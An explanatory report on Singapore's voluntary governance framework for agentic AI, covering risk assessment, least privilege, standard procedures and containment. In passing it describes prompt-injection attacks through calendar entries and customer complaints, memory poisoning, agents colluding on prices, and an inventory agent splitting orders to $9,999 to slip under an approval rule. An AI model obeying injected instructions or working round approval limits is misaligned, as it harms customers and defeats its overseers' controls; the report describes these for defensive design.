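# Safeguards for AI agents in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI

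## What the framework is and which AI agents it covers

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that use AI agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that promotes Singapore's digital economy and regulates telecommunications and media, wrote the guidelines. An agent is software built on a generative AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a user's goal. For example, an agent dealing with a late parcel might look up the order, change the delivery record and email the courier, whereas a chatbot would only answer a question about it. The guidelines cover how agents can go wrong and the safeguards that reduce the risk, such as software limits on what an agent can access and rules about which employee has to approve a payment.

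### Origins and versions

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's statement that day, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises on deploying agents responsibly.

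*Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, traces the framework's origins to one for traditional AI (mostly systems that classify or predict), first published in 2019, with a second edition in 2020. Singapore also already had guidance on generative AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says the older principles of transparency, accountability and fairness still apply, but what they require of software that acts has to be worked out. Accountability, for example, is fairly easy to assign when a program follows the same steps every time, but harder when an agent chooses its steps as it goes and the model, the tools and the agent itself come from three different suppliers.

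IMDA calls the framework a living document and revised it within four months. Version 1.5 came out on 20 May 2026 during ATxSummit, a technology conference, as MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reported, and IMDA updated it again on 5 June. More than 60 companies had commented on version 1.0. In response, IMDA added a discussion of the risks that arise when several agents work together, and made system complexity and the use of agents from outside suppliers factors in risk assessment. It also added advice on when to rely on rules in software and when to rely on written instructions to the model, a procedure for reviewing changes, and signs that human reviewers have stopped paying attention. The revised text includes fifteen case studies and a fuller warning that staff may lose skills they no longer practise. Baker McKenzie found the new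 guidance clearer, above all on systems of several agents.

The framework does not bind anyone by itself. MDDI (2026) described it as guidance when answering a parliamentary question in May 2026. IMDA addresses it to deployers, meaning organisations that use an agent, whether they built it or bought it. A bank that writes its own agent is a deployer, and so is a shop that rents one from a software vendor, though the shop can see and change far less of its agent.

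IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent and works from common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that the user sets. It focuses on agents built on generative AI models and sets aside older kinds, such as programs that follow fixed rules. Many companies run pipelines that call a language model at fixed points, say to extract figures from a form and then to draft a letter, and the model cannot change the order. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute that IMDA draws on, does not count such a pipeline as an agent. IMDA is less strict, and observes that most agents in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy. A deployer probably gains little by arguing that its system falls outside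 the definition because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an early error can spread through a fixed pipeline much as it does through an agent's own plan.

### The parts of an agent

IMDA lists eight parts of an agent: model, instructions, memory, planning, tools, protocols, controls, and logging and monitoring. An invented example shows what each does. An office manager asks a scheduling agent to move Thursday's meeting with the caterer to next week and let everyone know.

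The deployer wrote the agent's instructions long before this request arrived. They set the agent's role and limits in plain sentences, for example that it arranges meetings for this office and books nothing before nine. The model receives these instructions together with the manager's request. It is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. The software around the model may add something from memory, such as earlier messages in the same conversation or a stored note from March that the caterer cannot do Mondays.

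The model uses this material to write a plan: find the meeting, look for a time next week when everyone is free, move the entry, and send the emails. Reid and colleagues caution that by "plan" they mean only output that people would associate with planning if it came from a human, and that the underlying mechanism need not resemble human thought.

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs tools to do things such as open a calendar. The model writes a request in a set format (search the calendar, this name, these dates), ordinary software carries out the search, and the result goes back to the model as text. The model then writes its next request. This cycle of reasoning, acting and observing is a common design. It makes agents useful because they can respond to results nobody foresaw, such as by trying Wednesday when Tuesday is full. It also causes many of their problems, because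 the model takes in everything the tools return in the same way. A stranger who types "forward all invitations to this address" into a calendar entry may pull the agent off its task, an attack that security specialists call prompt injection.

Protocols set the format of these exchanges. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol covers messages between agents, which the office would need if the caterer also had a scheduling agent. IMDA also mentions newer protocols from OpenAI, Google and Alipay for purchases.

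Controls keep an agent within set limits, and three kinds matter most for agents. Access controls determine what it can see, use or change. For example, an agent may be able to open the office's calendars but not the payroll. Guardrails check its behaviour before, during or after it acts, and might stop an email that contains a bank account number. Human approvals require it to wait for a person's consent, perhaps before any message leaves the company. Logging records each step so that someone can later trace the cause of a mistake, such as booking a caterer for the wrong day. IMDA added controls and logging to the list of core parts only in version 1.5.

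The word "guardrail" has a narrow meaning and a much wider one. IMDA lists guardrails as one kind of control, alongside access controls and approvals. At the launch, MDDI used the word for almost any measure that keeps AI safe, saying that Singapore puts guardrails in place while leaving space for innovation. IMDA sometimes uses it more broadly too, as when it asks cybersecurity teams to define "baseline security guardrails". A vendor who promises guardrails may therefore mean a check on every action, or little more than a policy document.

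### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents with the same eight parts can differ greatly in what they are free to do. IMDA divides this freedom into action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, and it depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to pursue its goal, and it depends on its instructions and on how much humans are involved.

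An agent's action-space grows as it gains access to more systems. Some agents have tools that work only in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which they can affect nothing else. Others can access the organisation's internal systems, or outside services as well. The action-space is also larger when an agent can write to a system as well as read from it. It is largest for a computer-use agent, which operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Such an agent can do almost anything a person could do at that computer, without anyone having defined a tool for the purpose.

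As for autonomy, a deployer can hand the agent a standard operating procedure (SOP), a fixed sequence of steps, or can tell it to use its own judgement. IMDA illustrates how the two aspects combine with four versions of a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files, but needs approval to read any particular file; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and modifies files, but only with human approval at each step, under a fixed SOP, or both |
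| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes, all independently |

The agent at the bottom left acts freely but cannot change anything. The one at the top right could rewrite the whole codebase, but a person or a set procedure controls each step. An agent's place in the grid does not depend on how capable its model is, so a deployer could put the same model in any of the four cells. The two aspects are not interchangeable as protection, because approval at each step works only while the approver actually reads the requests, whereas withholding write permission does not depend on anyone's attention.

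The framework describes four levels of human involvement. At "agent proposes, human operates", a person reviews and approves every action, so the office manager would confirm the calendar search, the new time and each email. At "agent and human collaborate", the agent works alone but waits for approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making any payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. At "agent operates, human approves", the agent needs approval only for failures and critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a preset limit. At "agent operates, human observes", nobody approves anything while the task runs, though someone may audit the actions later.

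### Five kinds of harm

Agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and those of language models, among them hallucination, the fluent production of false statements. IMDA regards the risks as familiar ones that surface in new places. A chatbot that hallucinates gives a wrong answer. An agent that hallucinates may draw up a plan that cannot reach the goal, call a tool that does not exist, or call the right tool with the wrong date. The harm that follows can take five forms:

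- Erroneous actions. An agent books a medical appointment for the wrong day and the patient's health suffers, or it writes flawed code that attackers later exploit.
- Unauthorised actions. An agent goes beyond its permitted scope, for instance by making a payment that company policy reserves for a manager's approval.
- Biased or unfair actions. An agent favours some vendors in procurement without good reason, or treats groups of applicants unequally in hiring or in the award of grants.
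- Data breaches. An agent exposes or wrongly alters sensitive data. In a case that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described in October 2026, as AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported, an agent handling a marketplace sale gave the buyer the seller's home address.
- Disruption of connected systems. An agent deletes the code that runs a live service, or swamps another system with requests.

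These categories describe outcomes, and one event can fall under several. The marketplace agent also arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge, which looks like an unauthorised action as well as a data breach. The categories don't identify causes. Data can leak because an attacker tricked the agent or because the agent never treated the data, such as a home address, as sensitive, and a defence against attackers does little to prevent the second kind of leak.

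Agents' speed makes all five harder to contain because an agent can finish a harmful action before any oversight mechanism catches it. IMDA identifies two problems with constant human monitoring: alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has worked well so far.

### Risks when agents work together

Many deployments use a multi-agent system, in which two or more agents pass work or information to one another. In a sequential design, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In other designs, a supervisor agent assigns tasks to specialists, or the agents form a swarm, working at the same time and passing tasks among themselves. Splitting the work can make a system safer, since each specialist can have its own short list of tools and permissions and no single agent needs access to everything. But the agents have to share context and memory,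 and sensitive data can end up with a less secure agent. Reid and colleagues caution more generally that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system.

In one example of a cascading error, a forecasting agent at an invented manufacturer misreads a bar chart and takes 10.5K units for 105K. A procurement agent orders materials for the larger number at rush prices. A planning agent receives the forecast along with news of the incoming materials, which appears to confirm it, and reorganises the whole factory. A logistics agent books trucks and warehouse space across three states. Only the forecasting agent has made a mistake in its own task, but the error grows because the other agents accept the information they receive. A human colleague might well have questioned the number. IMDA notes that errors can also cascade within a single agent, when a mistake in one step feeds into later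 ones.

Agent sprawl is more of a management problem. Departments create agents faster than anyone tracks them, and eventually nobody can tell where a given agent came from. Older agents also communicate badly with newer ones.

Miscoordination happens when agents on the same job understand it differently. Reid and colleagues imagine a power cut in which an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally. When they do, the substation fails again.

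Conflict arises when agents have incompatible goals. In IMDA's example, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. In a more elaborate example from the Gradient Institute's report, one agent has to keep a retailer's shelves full and another has to keep cash from being tied up in stock. The cash agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, and the inventory agent responds by splitting its large orders into purchases of $9,999. This matters for safeguard design because the approval rule stays in force but doesn't stop the large orders.

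Collusion here means that agents coordinate without anyone instructing them to. For example, pricing agents at competing companies might observe one another's prices and settle on higher ones. Researchers have studied this in simpler pricing algorithms and are still studying it in agents built on language models.

The substation, manufacturer and retailer examples illustrate mechanisms, and none describes a loss at a real company. Reid and colleagues also limited their analysis to agents under one organisation's control, so it offers little on agents that interact across company boundaries, where neither side can inspect the other's system. IMDA writes that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems bring risks of a different kind. It expects some behaviour that testing each agent alone would not predict, because the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially as agents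 interact.

IMDA's list of risks omits monoculture collapse, which Reid and colleagues describe in the Gradient Institute's report. Agents that vote on an answer can correct one another's errors, but agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. The omission is a little surprising, since one monitoring method IMDA recommends is to have agents watch other agents.

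### The four dimensions

IMDA groups its recommendations into four dimensions. First, the deployer assesses and bounds the risks by deciding whether the task suits an agent and, during planning, limiting the tools, data and freedom the agent will have. Second, it makes humans meaningfully accountable by assigning responsibilities within the organisation and among its suppliers, and by setting checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. Third, it applies technical controls and processes throughout the agent's life. It builds in controls during development, tests the agent before release, then rolls it out gradually and monitors it. Fourth, it enables end users to act responsibly by telling people that they are dealing with an agent and what it can do, and by training the employees who work with one.

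Bounding comes first because limits set at the planning stage still apply when no one is monitoring the agents. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every workflow once there are many agents.

The deployer returns to the earlier dimensions when monitoring turns up an anomaly. Suppose the scheduling agent's logs show that it has been emailing people outside the company whom nobody invited. The deployer could add a sentence to the agent's instructions, but under the framework it would also go back to the beginning, reassess how much harm an agent with access to outside email could do, and perhaps take that access away. If it did, the office manager would have to send the caterer's email by hand, and the deployer would need to add a test case to confirm that the agent can no longer send it.

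## Assessing the risk before giving a task to an agent

IMDA wants the deployer to decide whether a task suits an agent before anyone builds or buys one. The deployer estimates the risk, which IMDA treats as a function of likelihood (how probable it is that something goes wrong) and impact (how bad the result would be). Version 1.5 adds that the deployer should weigh this risk against the benefits, and that deterministic workflows, meaning software that follows fixed rules, may serve some tasks better. IMDA offers no test for recognising such tasks, but a reasonable one is whether somebody could write down every rule in advance. That is possible for payroll, where a language model would only add new sources of error, but not for answering letters of complaint.

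### Factors that affect impact

IMDA lists five factors that make a failure more or less serious, and version 1.5 expands most of them.

How much error is tolerable depends on the setting. Mistakes are less tolerable in a financial transaction, where they cost somebody money, than in the summary of an internal meeting, where they are a nuisance. Version 1.5 of the framework added that deployers should also consider how many business processes rely on the agent and how critical those processes are.

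An agent with access to sensitive data, such as customers' details, could leak it. Version 1.5 treats persistent memory as an extra risk, because an agent that keeps notes between sessions may store one customer's details and repeat them to another.

An agent with access to external systems can pass data to third parties or overwhelm their systems with requests, which an agent whose tools are all internal or sandboxed cannot do.

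The scope of an agent's actions is much the same as its action-space, and a larger scope can make a failure worse. In January, IMDA compared an agent that has a few tools with one that has unlimited use of a browser. Version 1.5 counts actions instead of tools, a small but sensible change because a single tool may allow many actions. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) makes the same point in presenting a risk framework developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Its example is a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub, through which an agent can both read proposed changes and commit its own code.

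An action is reversible if someone can undo it. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting it put on the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email to a customer. Version 1.5 points out that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations. For example, a database entry is easy to delete, but deleting it may not cancel a sale that the entry has already committed the company to.

### Factors that affect likelihood

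Another five factors affect how often things go wrong. More autonomy makes an agent less predictable, so an agent that chooses every step itself is more likely to make mistakes than one that follows a standard operating procedure. Mistakes are also more likely when a task is complex, which depends on the number of steps and how much analysis each step needs. IMDA contrasts a simple task, extracting action points from a meeting transcript, with a more complex one, applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to requests from outsiders.

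A short calculation shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, so that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of completing a 20-step task without any mistake is then 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If an agent makes an error in one step out of 100, it fails nearly one in five 20-step tasks and completes only 37% of 100-step tasks correctly. To get 20-step tasks right 99% of the time, it would have to succeed at about 99.95% of steps, or make one error in 2,000.

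Real errors tend to cluster in difficult cases rather than occur independently, which leaves more of the other tasks free of mistakes. An agent that receives an error message can also often try again. Both effects would push the success rate above 82%. But the calculation treats every failure alike, and an early mistake that nobody notices can grow in later steps, as the misread bar chart did at the invented manufacturer. A deployer should regard the 99% as a placeholder until it has its own test results.

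Access to external systems appears in this list as well as among the impact factors, because outside material can carry prompt injections and other attacks. The risk depends on who maintains the material. A web page, which anyone can publish, is riskier than a company knowledge base maintained by a trusted internal team.

IMDA added the last two factors in version 1.5. One is whether an outside party provides or operates the agent, which limits what the deployer can see and control. This makes the likelihood of failure harder for the deployer to estimate, though a vendor's agent may be no more likely to fail than one built in-house, and may well be less likely. The other is system complexity, as when several agents make decisions together, hand work to one another or form feedback loops. IMDA notes that a combination of other factors, such as a complex task and a high degree of autonomy,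 can also make a system complex.

### Combining the factors

IMDA describes the lists as non-exhaustive and attaches no scores, weights or thresholds to them, so no combination of answers makes an agent "high-risk" or rules it out. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) contrasts this approach with that of the EU AI Act, which sorts risk into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

The deployer therefore has to decide how to measure each factor, how much weight to give it and what level of risk is too high. Multiplying likelihood by impact is the obvious method, but it can give frequent small losses the same score as rare large ones. An error that costs $50 and happens once in 100 tasks has the same expected cost, 50 cents per task, as one that costs $50,000 and happens once in 100,000 tasks. A small company could absorb the $50 errors indefinitely but might not survive a $50,000 one. Adding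 up scores may count autonomy and task complexity twice, once on their own and again under system complexity.

Leaving these choices open lets a bank and a corner shop use the same document, but it also means two companies can follow the framework, assess identical agents and reach opposite conclusions. A manager who has already decided to deploy an agent can choose weights that support that decision, so it would be sensible to set the weights before assessing any particular agent.

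### A refund agent, factor by factor

A hypothetical online kitchenware shop is considering using an agent to handle refund requests. Ordinary software already pays refunds when the warehouse scans an unopened item back in, because the rules for that are simple. The agent would handle the other 1,000 requests the shop receives each month, in which customers describe problems such as a cracked bowl or a parcel that never came. It would read the message, find the order, check the delivery record and refund policy, decide whether to pay a refund, pay any that is due, and write and send the customer an email. Orders go up to $2,000, but 900 of the 1,000 requests are for $100 or less.

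The shop might compare this plan with a read-only version, in which the agent recommends a decision and drafts the email, and an employee pays the refund and sends the email.

| Factor | Agent as planned | Read-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Low, because the agent moves money | Higher, because an employee decides before money moves |
| Sensitive data | Names, addresses and purchases, with no memory between cases | The same |
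| External systems (impact) | Payment company and outgoing email | None |
| Scope of actions | Reads orders, pays refunds, sends emails | Reads orders |
| Reversibility | Poor: the shop can rarely recover a refund and cannot recall an email | Nothing to reverse |
| Autonomy | Decides each case under a written policy | Recommends under the same policy |
| Task complexity | Eight steps, with some judgement about damage | Six steps, with the same judgement |
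| External systems (likelihood) | Reads messages from anybody | The same |
| Outside operators | The shop runs the agent but buys in the model | The same |
| System complexity | One agent | The same |

Read-only access improves most of the impact factors but barely changes likelihood. The agent would misjudge about as many requests as before, but a misjudgement does no harm until an employee acts on it. The shop also loses much of the benefit, because someone has to handle all 1,000 requests.

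A refund cap is a narrower change. Suppose the payment software rejects any refund from the agent above $100 and passes the request to an employee. The largest single mistaken refund falls from $2,000 to $100, and the agent still handles 900 requests a month. The cap doesn't affect the emails, which could still disclose a customer's address. It also doesn't limit the number of refunds, so a fraudster who finds wording that persuades the agent can use it again from other accounts. Five hundred false claims at $100 each would cost $50,000. A second cap on the day's total, say $3,000, would stop the fraud after 30 refunds. It would rarely delay honest customers, because the shop receives about 30 requests for $100 or less a day.

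Eight steps at 99% reliability give a success rate of about 92%, so about 77 of the original 1,000 requests would go wrong each month. The shop can tell from the factor list that the $100 cap makes most of those mistakes affordable and that the emails need separate attention, but not whether that number of mistakes is acceptable.

### Threat modelling and taint tracing

The 92% figure covers accidents, but an attacker can make the agent fail deliberately. IMDA therefore also recommends threat modelling, which means working out systematically how an attacker could compromise the system. The resulting threat model describes each attack as a specific sequence of events, so that the shop can see where to put a safeguard. For example, a customer hides an instruction in a complaint, and the agent obeys it and emails the attacker another customer's order history. "The agent might leak data" would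 be too vague to defend against. IMDA names three common threats: memory poisoning (planting false information in what the agent stores), tool misuse, and privilege compromise, in which attackers gain the use of permissions they should not have. Deployers should update the threat model regularly, because risk assessment is continuous.

The framework's June text refers readers to a draft addendum on securing agentic AI from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) for instructions on how to do this. That reference is out of date, because CSA released the final addendum on 17 June 2026, twelve days after IMDA's last update (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Like the framework, the addendum is voluntary. It asks system owners to assess the system's level of autonomy, carry out threat modelling, identify the risks that come with the agent's capabilities, and add controls to address them. CSA names rogue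 actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as the two main risks. Companies that rent an agent can use the same exercise to tell the vendor which risks concern them and ask what controls exist. The addendum covers only cybersecurity, so deployers need other guidance on unfair decisions.

IMDA recommends taint tracing for complex systems. The deployer maps the workflows and follows untrusted data through them, treating everything the data touches as untrusted too. *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a stricter form in which software marks a run as tainted once untrusted data enters it. From then on, the software either blocks sensitive tools, such as those that send email or complete a purchase, or requires a person to reauthorise their use.

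For the refund agent, the trace begins at the customer's message. The model reads the message, so its decision is tainted, and so are the refund and the email that follow. The map shows a direct path from the message box, where anyone can type, to the shop's money and its customers' data. The stricter form is limited here because every run begins with a customer's message and is tainted from the first step, so an employee would have to authorise every refund. The shop may do better to restrict what a tainted run can do, for example by letting the email tool send only to the address on the order.

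How well taint tracing works depends on how freely the agent can choose its steps. If the steps always come in the same order, or the model chooses only at fixed branching points and never loops back, a designer can list every path and check each one. A fully autonomous agent can revise its plan and call any tool at any moment. With three tools and ten steps, it could follow 3^10, or 59,049, different sequences, and NVIDIA considers tracing in such systems "almost intractable" in general. It suggests cleaning untrusted data as it comes in and, if possible, marking tainted runs as they happen. The last resort is to require manual approval for every sensitive tool.

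NVIDIA also disagrees somewhat with IMDA about autonomy, which IMDA counts as a factor that makes errors more likely. NVIDIA argues that risk comes mostly from an agent's tools, so more autonomy does not in itself mean more risk but mainly makes the risk harder to assess. An agent without sensitive tools can do little worse than misinform people, however autonomous it is. The two views are compatible if IMDA means ordinary mistakes and NVIDIA means attacks. For the refund agent, NVIDIA's view suggests working on the payment and email tools first, and a deployer with little time should probably do so.

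Khoo and colleagues consider threat modelling highly complex, especially for developers with no training in cybersecurity, and propose that an organisation keep a shared register of risks. Each entry links a part or capability of the agent to a way it can fail and the harm that results. In one of their examples, a malicious website uses prompt injection to manipulate an agent with internet access. A team building a new agent can then look up its capabilities, such as making payments, instead of starting from scratch. They suggest keeping only the risks that research or industry cases support, which makes the register manageable but means it will miss any kind of failure that nobody has documented yet.

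### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

IMDA's fullest example of a risk assessment comes from Dayos, a Singapore-based company that automates back-office work. It replaced its own installation of ServiceNow, a widely used system for handling IT requests, with an agent built on its product Hero. The change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of IT ticket on three questions:

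- Severity: how bad is it if the agent gets this wrong?
- Reversibility: can anyone undo the action?
- Feasibility of oversight: could a person realistically review each step?

The scores put each type of ticket into one of three tiers. Tier 1 holds 60% of tickets, including password resets, access requests and status questions, which Dayos rated low in severity and fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until it can close the ticket. No engineer takes part. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.

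Tier 2 holds 30%, with moderate severity and partial reversibility. Examples include changes to the list of accounts in the company's ledger and failed connections between systems. The agent checks logs, queries the systems involved, identifies the probable cause and proposes a fix in writing, but a qualified engineer must approve the fix before it is applied. The remaining 10%, in Tier 3, are releases of software into live use and changes to security or permissions. The agent does not handle these, though Dayos will reconsider some as safeguards improve.

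None of the three questions concerns likelihood. That is defensible, because before the agent handles any tickets, a company can judge whether an action is reversible but can only guess at the error rate. The Tier 1 rating is more doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, Dayos can change the password again, but it cannot undo what the impostor has already read. Asking the requester to confirm catches misunderstandings but does not stop a requester who is lying. The agent also judges each ticket's urgency and complexity before resolving it or passing it on. If it mistakes a change of permissions for a routine access request, a Tier 3 job could get Tier 1 treatment.

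The case shows that a company can turn the framework's factors into a working procedure in a few weeks. It is weak evidence that the procedure is safe, since IMDA's account includes no error rates or audit results. Dayos also has a product to sell. In its press release on the framework, Dayos (2026) advertised Hero from $60,000 a year and presented the framework as a checklist for buyers. In a later release, Dayos reported that the agent resolves 60% of Tier 1 tickets by itself. If Tier 1 makes up 60% of all tickets, as in IMDA's account, the agent resolves only about 36% of all tickets by itself.

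### Residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a deployer has chosen a suitable task and applied safeguards. IMDA says some risk will always remain, and Khoo and colleagues expect it to be significant even after several controls, because the field is changing so fast. The organisation must decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable and, if so, accept it. In its passage on residual risk, IMDA does not specify who within the organisation should make that decision or what counts as tolerable.

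The kitchenware shop can put a figure on part of the risk. With the $100 cap, the agent handles 900 requests a month, and at a 92% success rate it gets about 70 wrong. If every mistake were an undeserved refund of the full $100, the shop would lose $7,000 a month. The actual loss would be lower because some mistakes would be unjustified refusals or muddled emails. If an employee needs five minutes per request, the agent saves 75 hours of work a month. In the worst case, the loss would outweigh that saving, so the shop would want testing to show a higher success rate before going ahead.

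A leaked address is harder to put a dollar figure on, and the harm falls on a customer who had no say in the decision. The shop's owner should therefore consider the emails separately instead of weighing them against the hours saved. Whoever accepts the risk accepts it only for the agent as it was at the time. If the shop raises the cap to $500 for the Christmas season, the largest single mistake costs five times as much, and somebody has to decide again whether to accept the risk.

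## Limits on an agent's tools, freedom and reach

After deciding that a task suits an agent, deployers should set three kinds of limit at the planning stage, IMDA recommends. Least privilege restricts the agent's tools and data, a standard operating procedure (SOP) restricts its freedom to choose its own steps, and containment restricts the damage when it malfunctions. Version 1.0 included all three. Version 1.5 added that deployers should prefer deterministic limits, which software enforces the same way every time, to instructions that the model may not follow. For less reliable limits, IMDA wants extra monitoring or human review to catch the failures.

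### Least privilege

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the tools, data and permissions its task needs. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that does not need web search because it already has the latest software documentation. In version 1.5, IMDA also suggests dividing agents by function. If one agent runs the IT helpdesk and another answers questions about pay and leave, someone who tricks the helpdesk agent cannot reach salary records through it.

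*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a deployer has to define least privilege. The invented kitchenware shop could apply them to its refund agent:

- Tools. The agent can look up orders and deliveries, pay refunds and send emails. It has no tool for changing prices.
- Steps. The refund tool works only after the agent has found the order and checked the delivery record.
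- Details of each action. A refund cannot exceed $100 and can go only to the card that paid for the order.
- Data. The order tool returns the order in question and leaves out the customer's other purchases.
- Delegation. If the agent hands the writing of emails to a second agent, the second one cannot pay refunds.

Software around the model enforces all of these, so they hold whether a bad request comes from a misread price or a persuasive fraudster.

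Most organisations start from much broader permissions, because they designed their access controls for people and ordinary services. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub. A user can connect an agent with a classic personal access token, which works like a password for software. If the token carries GitHub's general permission for repositories, an agent that only needs to read bug reports in one project still gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can access.

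Giving agents tools they don't need may matter because some agents use tools with broad permissions when narrower ones would do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each task came with six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could do the job alone. Six of the models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks when there were still narrow ones they had not tried. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% of tasks, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so in less than 10%.

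The researchers also made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool straight away in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. So 48 of its 53 lapses followed a fault unrelated to permissions. Written instructions helped only a little once tools began to fail. Extra training helped much more, but a deployer that buys its model often cannot retrain it. Newer models may choose better, but connection errors are so common that removing unnecessary tools seems safer than relying on the model not to use them.

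Removing a tool the agent never needed does not hinder its work. Other limits block legitimate work as well as attacks, and *Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring these false denials, delays and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented. At the shop, the $100 cap means an employee has to handle 100 requests a month. At five minutes each, they take a little over eight hours, much of it probably spent on genuine claims.

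### Standard operating procedures

IMDA recommends standard operating procedures (SOPs) for process-driven tasks and cites a system built by Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and delivery company. Grab's staff write a procedure in ordinary language, indent the lines to show branches, and mark where the system should fetch data, such as order details. The software turns this into a tree in which each node is an action or a decision. A planning module then works through the tree with a conventional search algorithm, prompting the language model step by step and restricting the tools it can use. The model still makes judgements within a step, but the planner determines which step comes next. If a deployer instead wrote the procedure into the model's instructions, the model might skip a check or invent one.

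Grab reports accuracy above 99.8%. Its agent for investigating hijacked accounts cut the time per investigation from 23 minutes to 3 and automated 87% of cases, with what Grab calls a "0 false rate". Grab does not define that rate or say how many cases it covers, so the figures are better evidence that the agent saves time than that it is always right.

An SOP could require the refund agent to find the order, check the delivery record and apply the refund policy before paying. But if a customer wants a replacement for a cracked bowl and the SOP has no branch for replacements, the agent has to refund her, refuse or pass her to an employee. The shop can add the branch, though every addition makes the SOP harder to maintain, and a mistake in the SOP affects every case.

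### Containment

Even an agent with few tools and a fixed procedure will sometimes malfunction. To limit the damage, the deployer decides where the agent runs, what it can reach and who can stop it. IMDA recommends self-contained environments with limited network and data access, particularly for high-risk tasks such as running code. If an agent in a sandbox writes a script that deletes every file it finds, the script can delete only the files in the sandbox. The operating system and the network enforce this boundary, so it can hold even when an attacker has taken control of the agent. However, the boundary may also stop the agent from downloading a software library it needs, and the agent's work has no effect outside the sandbox until somebody moves the result out.

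IMDA also asks for mechanisms and procedures to take agents offline. The shop's mechanism might be to cancel the agent's access to the payment company, which stops new refunds even if the agent's software no longer responds. The procedure would name an employee who may do this on a Sunday and another who takes over the requests. The agent saves 75 hours of work a month, so staff would have about 17 more hours of work if it were offline for a week.

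An off switch helps only after someone notices the problem. If a fraud began on Friday evening and nobody noticed until Monday morning, the shop could lose up to $12,000 despite its $3,000 daily cap, because the fraud would span four days.

### Computer-use agents

Setting limits tool by tool requires someone to have defined the tools. A computer-use agent has a single tool, the computer, which it can use to do anything its user account allows. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that access rules written for well-defined tools do not suit such agents. The shop can take the refund tool away from an ordinary agent, but a computer-use agent logged in to the payment company's website can still click the refund button, and perhaps also the one that changes the shop's bank details.

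*TClone* (2026) calls the underlying problem ambient authority, meaning that the agent inherits the privileges of the user or machine it controls, including saved logins, security keys and personal files. In test tasks in real applications, an unrestricted machine exposed over 100,000 files and more than 400 system calls (requests a program can make of the operating system). The tasks used roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files.

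These agents can also reach the same result by several routes, such as clicking through a website, typing a command or connecting directly to the service behind the site. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) considers an agent with permission to grant read access to one code repository. If someone approves the action on screen and the agent then switches to the direct connection, the approval may carry over to a route with different default settings, and a limit on the browser alone would not cover that route.

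The deployer therefore has to set limits on things that every route depends on:

| Where the limit sits | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Anything the account has no permission to do, by any route | Misuse of permissions the account does have, such as a refund to the wrong customer |
| Permitted websites | Visits to an attacker's page | Harmful text or wrong clicks on a permitted site |
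| Network | Connections from any program on the machine to unapproved servers | Leaks through an approved service, such as email |

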